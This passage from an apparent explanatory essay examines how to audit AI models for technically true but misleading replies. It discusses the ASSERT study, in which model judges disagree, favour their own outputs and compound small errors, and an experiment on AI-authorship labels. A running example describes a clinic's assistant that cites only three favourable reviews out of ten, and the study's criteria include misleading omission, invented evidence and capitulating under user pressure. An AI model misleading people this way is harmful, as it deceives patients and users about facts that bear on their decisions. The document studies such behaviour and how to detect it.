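Another limitation is that "likely interpretation" does not record what readers concluded. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, extracted the evidence, and a model drafted the labels before people checked them. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the five models tested, so some of its agreement with the annotations may reflect its part in producing them. A more direct audit would show ordinary readers the replies and ask what they now believe. The FTC already accepts this kind of evidence when it is unclear what an advertisement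 implies to consumers.

### When the auditor is also a model

Surveys are slow and expensive, so many auditors use a language model as the judge. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of model. Its definition of deception is broad enough to cover the clinic's reviews, because it includes false impressions that a system conveys through implicature, presupposition or selective omission, and does not require intent. For example, a system that says "The plan is approved" fails if it doesn't mention that the approval depends on a safety review.

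The judge scores each conversation on ten criteria. Six are faults, such as misleading omission, invented evidence and unjustified agreement with the user. The other four are things a system should do when the situation calls for them, such as admitting uncertainty. Failing any one criterion fails the whole conversation. The judge compares the conversation with documents that the auditor supplies as the facts, so an auditor of the clinic's assistant would have to supply all ten reviews, because the reply would look fine against only the three favourable ones.

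The researchers had a model play a user who pressured each of three systems, for instance by asserting something false or asking for an official account. Three models each judged all 120 conversations per system. The table shows the share each judge passed.

| System tested | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 80% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 97% | 99% |
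| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 67% | 97% |

The judges differed on which system was the most honest. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each ranked itself first, as one would expect if models favour their own answers, but Grok 4.3 did not. For the conversations with GPT-5.5, the GPT-5.5 and Claude judges' overall results were only two percentage points apart, but both judges failed only 10 of the 36 conversations that at least one of them failed. The Claude judge was more likely to fault a system for backing down under pressure, and the GPT-5.5 judge for getting a fact wrong.

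GPT-5.5's pass rate also rose from 82% to more than 90% when a different model played the user, and it exceeded 90% when the judge needed unambiguous evidence to fail a conversation. Repeating the original test with new conversations gave pass rates between 82% and 87%, so chance alone does not explain these increases.

The scoring rule can also create failures. Suppose that all ten criteria apply and that a judge wrongly fails an honest system on each of them 2% of the time, independently. The chance that a perfectly honest conversation fails is then

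1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18,

which would produce a pass rate of 82%, the same as GPT-5.5's score in the original test. This does not show that its failures were mistakes, since not every criterion applies to every conversation and a judge's errors may be related. It does show that a judge with a low error rate on each criterion can make an honest system look fairly deceptive.

Fogliato and colleagues recommend naming the judge, trying reasonable alternatives and distrusting any difference between systems that is smaller than the difference between judges. But comparing judges only reveals where they disagree. To learn which judge is right about whether a true statement misleads, auditors would still need to know what human readers believed after reading it.

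### What an AI label changes

A regulator could require a label saying AI wrote a text, instead of examining what the text implies. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested such a label on a representative sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, on a page made to look like BBC News. Some read a one-sided article in favour of the policy and others read a balanced one. For about half of each group, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying ChatGPT had generated the report.

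The label lowered people's ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and their interest in learning more by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on their support for the policy or their general concern about misinformation.

The label also did not help readers single out the slanted article, because it reduced perceived accuracy by about the same small amount whether the article was one-sided or balanced. The reduction was roughly 0.08 points among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI and 0.24 among the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reduction came partly from unfamiliarity with the technology. If so, it may have changed as more people have started using these systems.

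The experiment's results may not fully apply to the clinic. It used one political topic, on which many people may already have had firm views, and readers saw the label only after finishing the article. A patient with no settled opinion about an operation might react differently. But she would learn nothing new from a label, because she already knows that she is talking to an AI assistant. She still wouldn't know that seven reviews are missing or that the clinic chose the ending to increase bookings.
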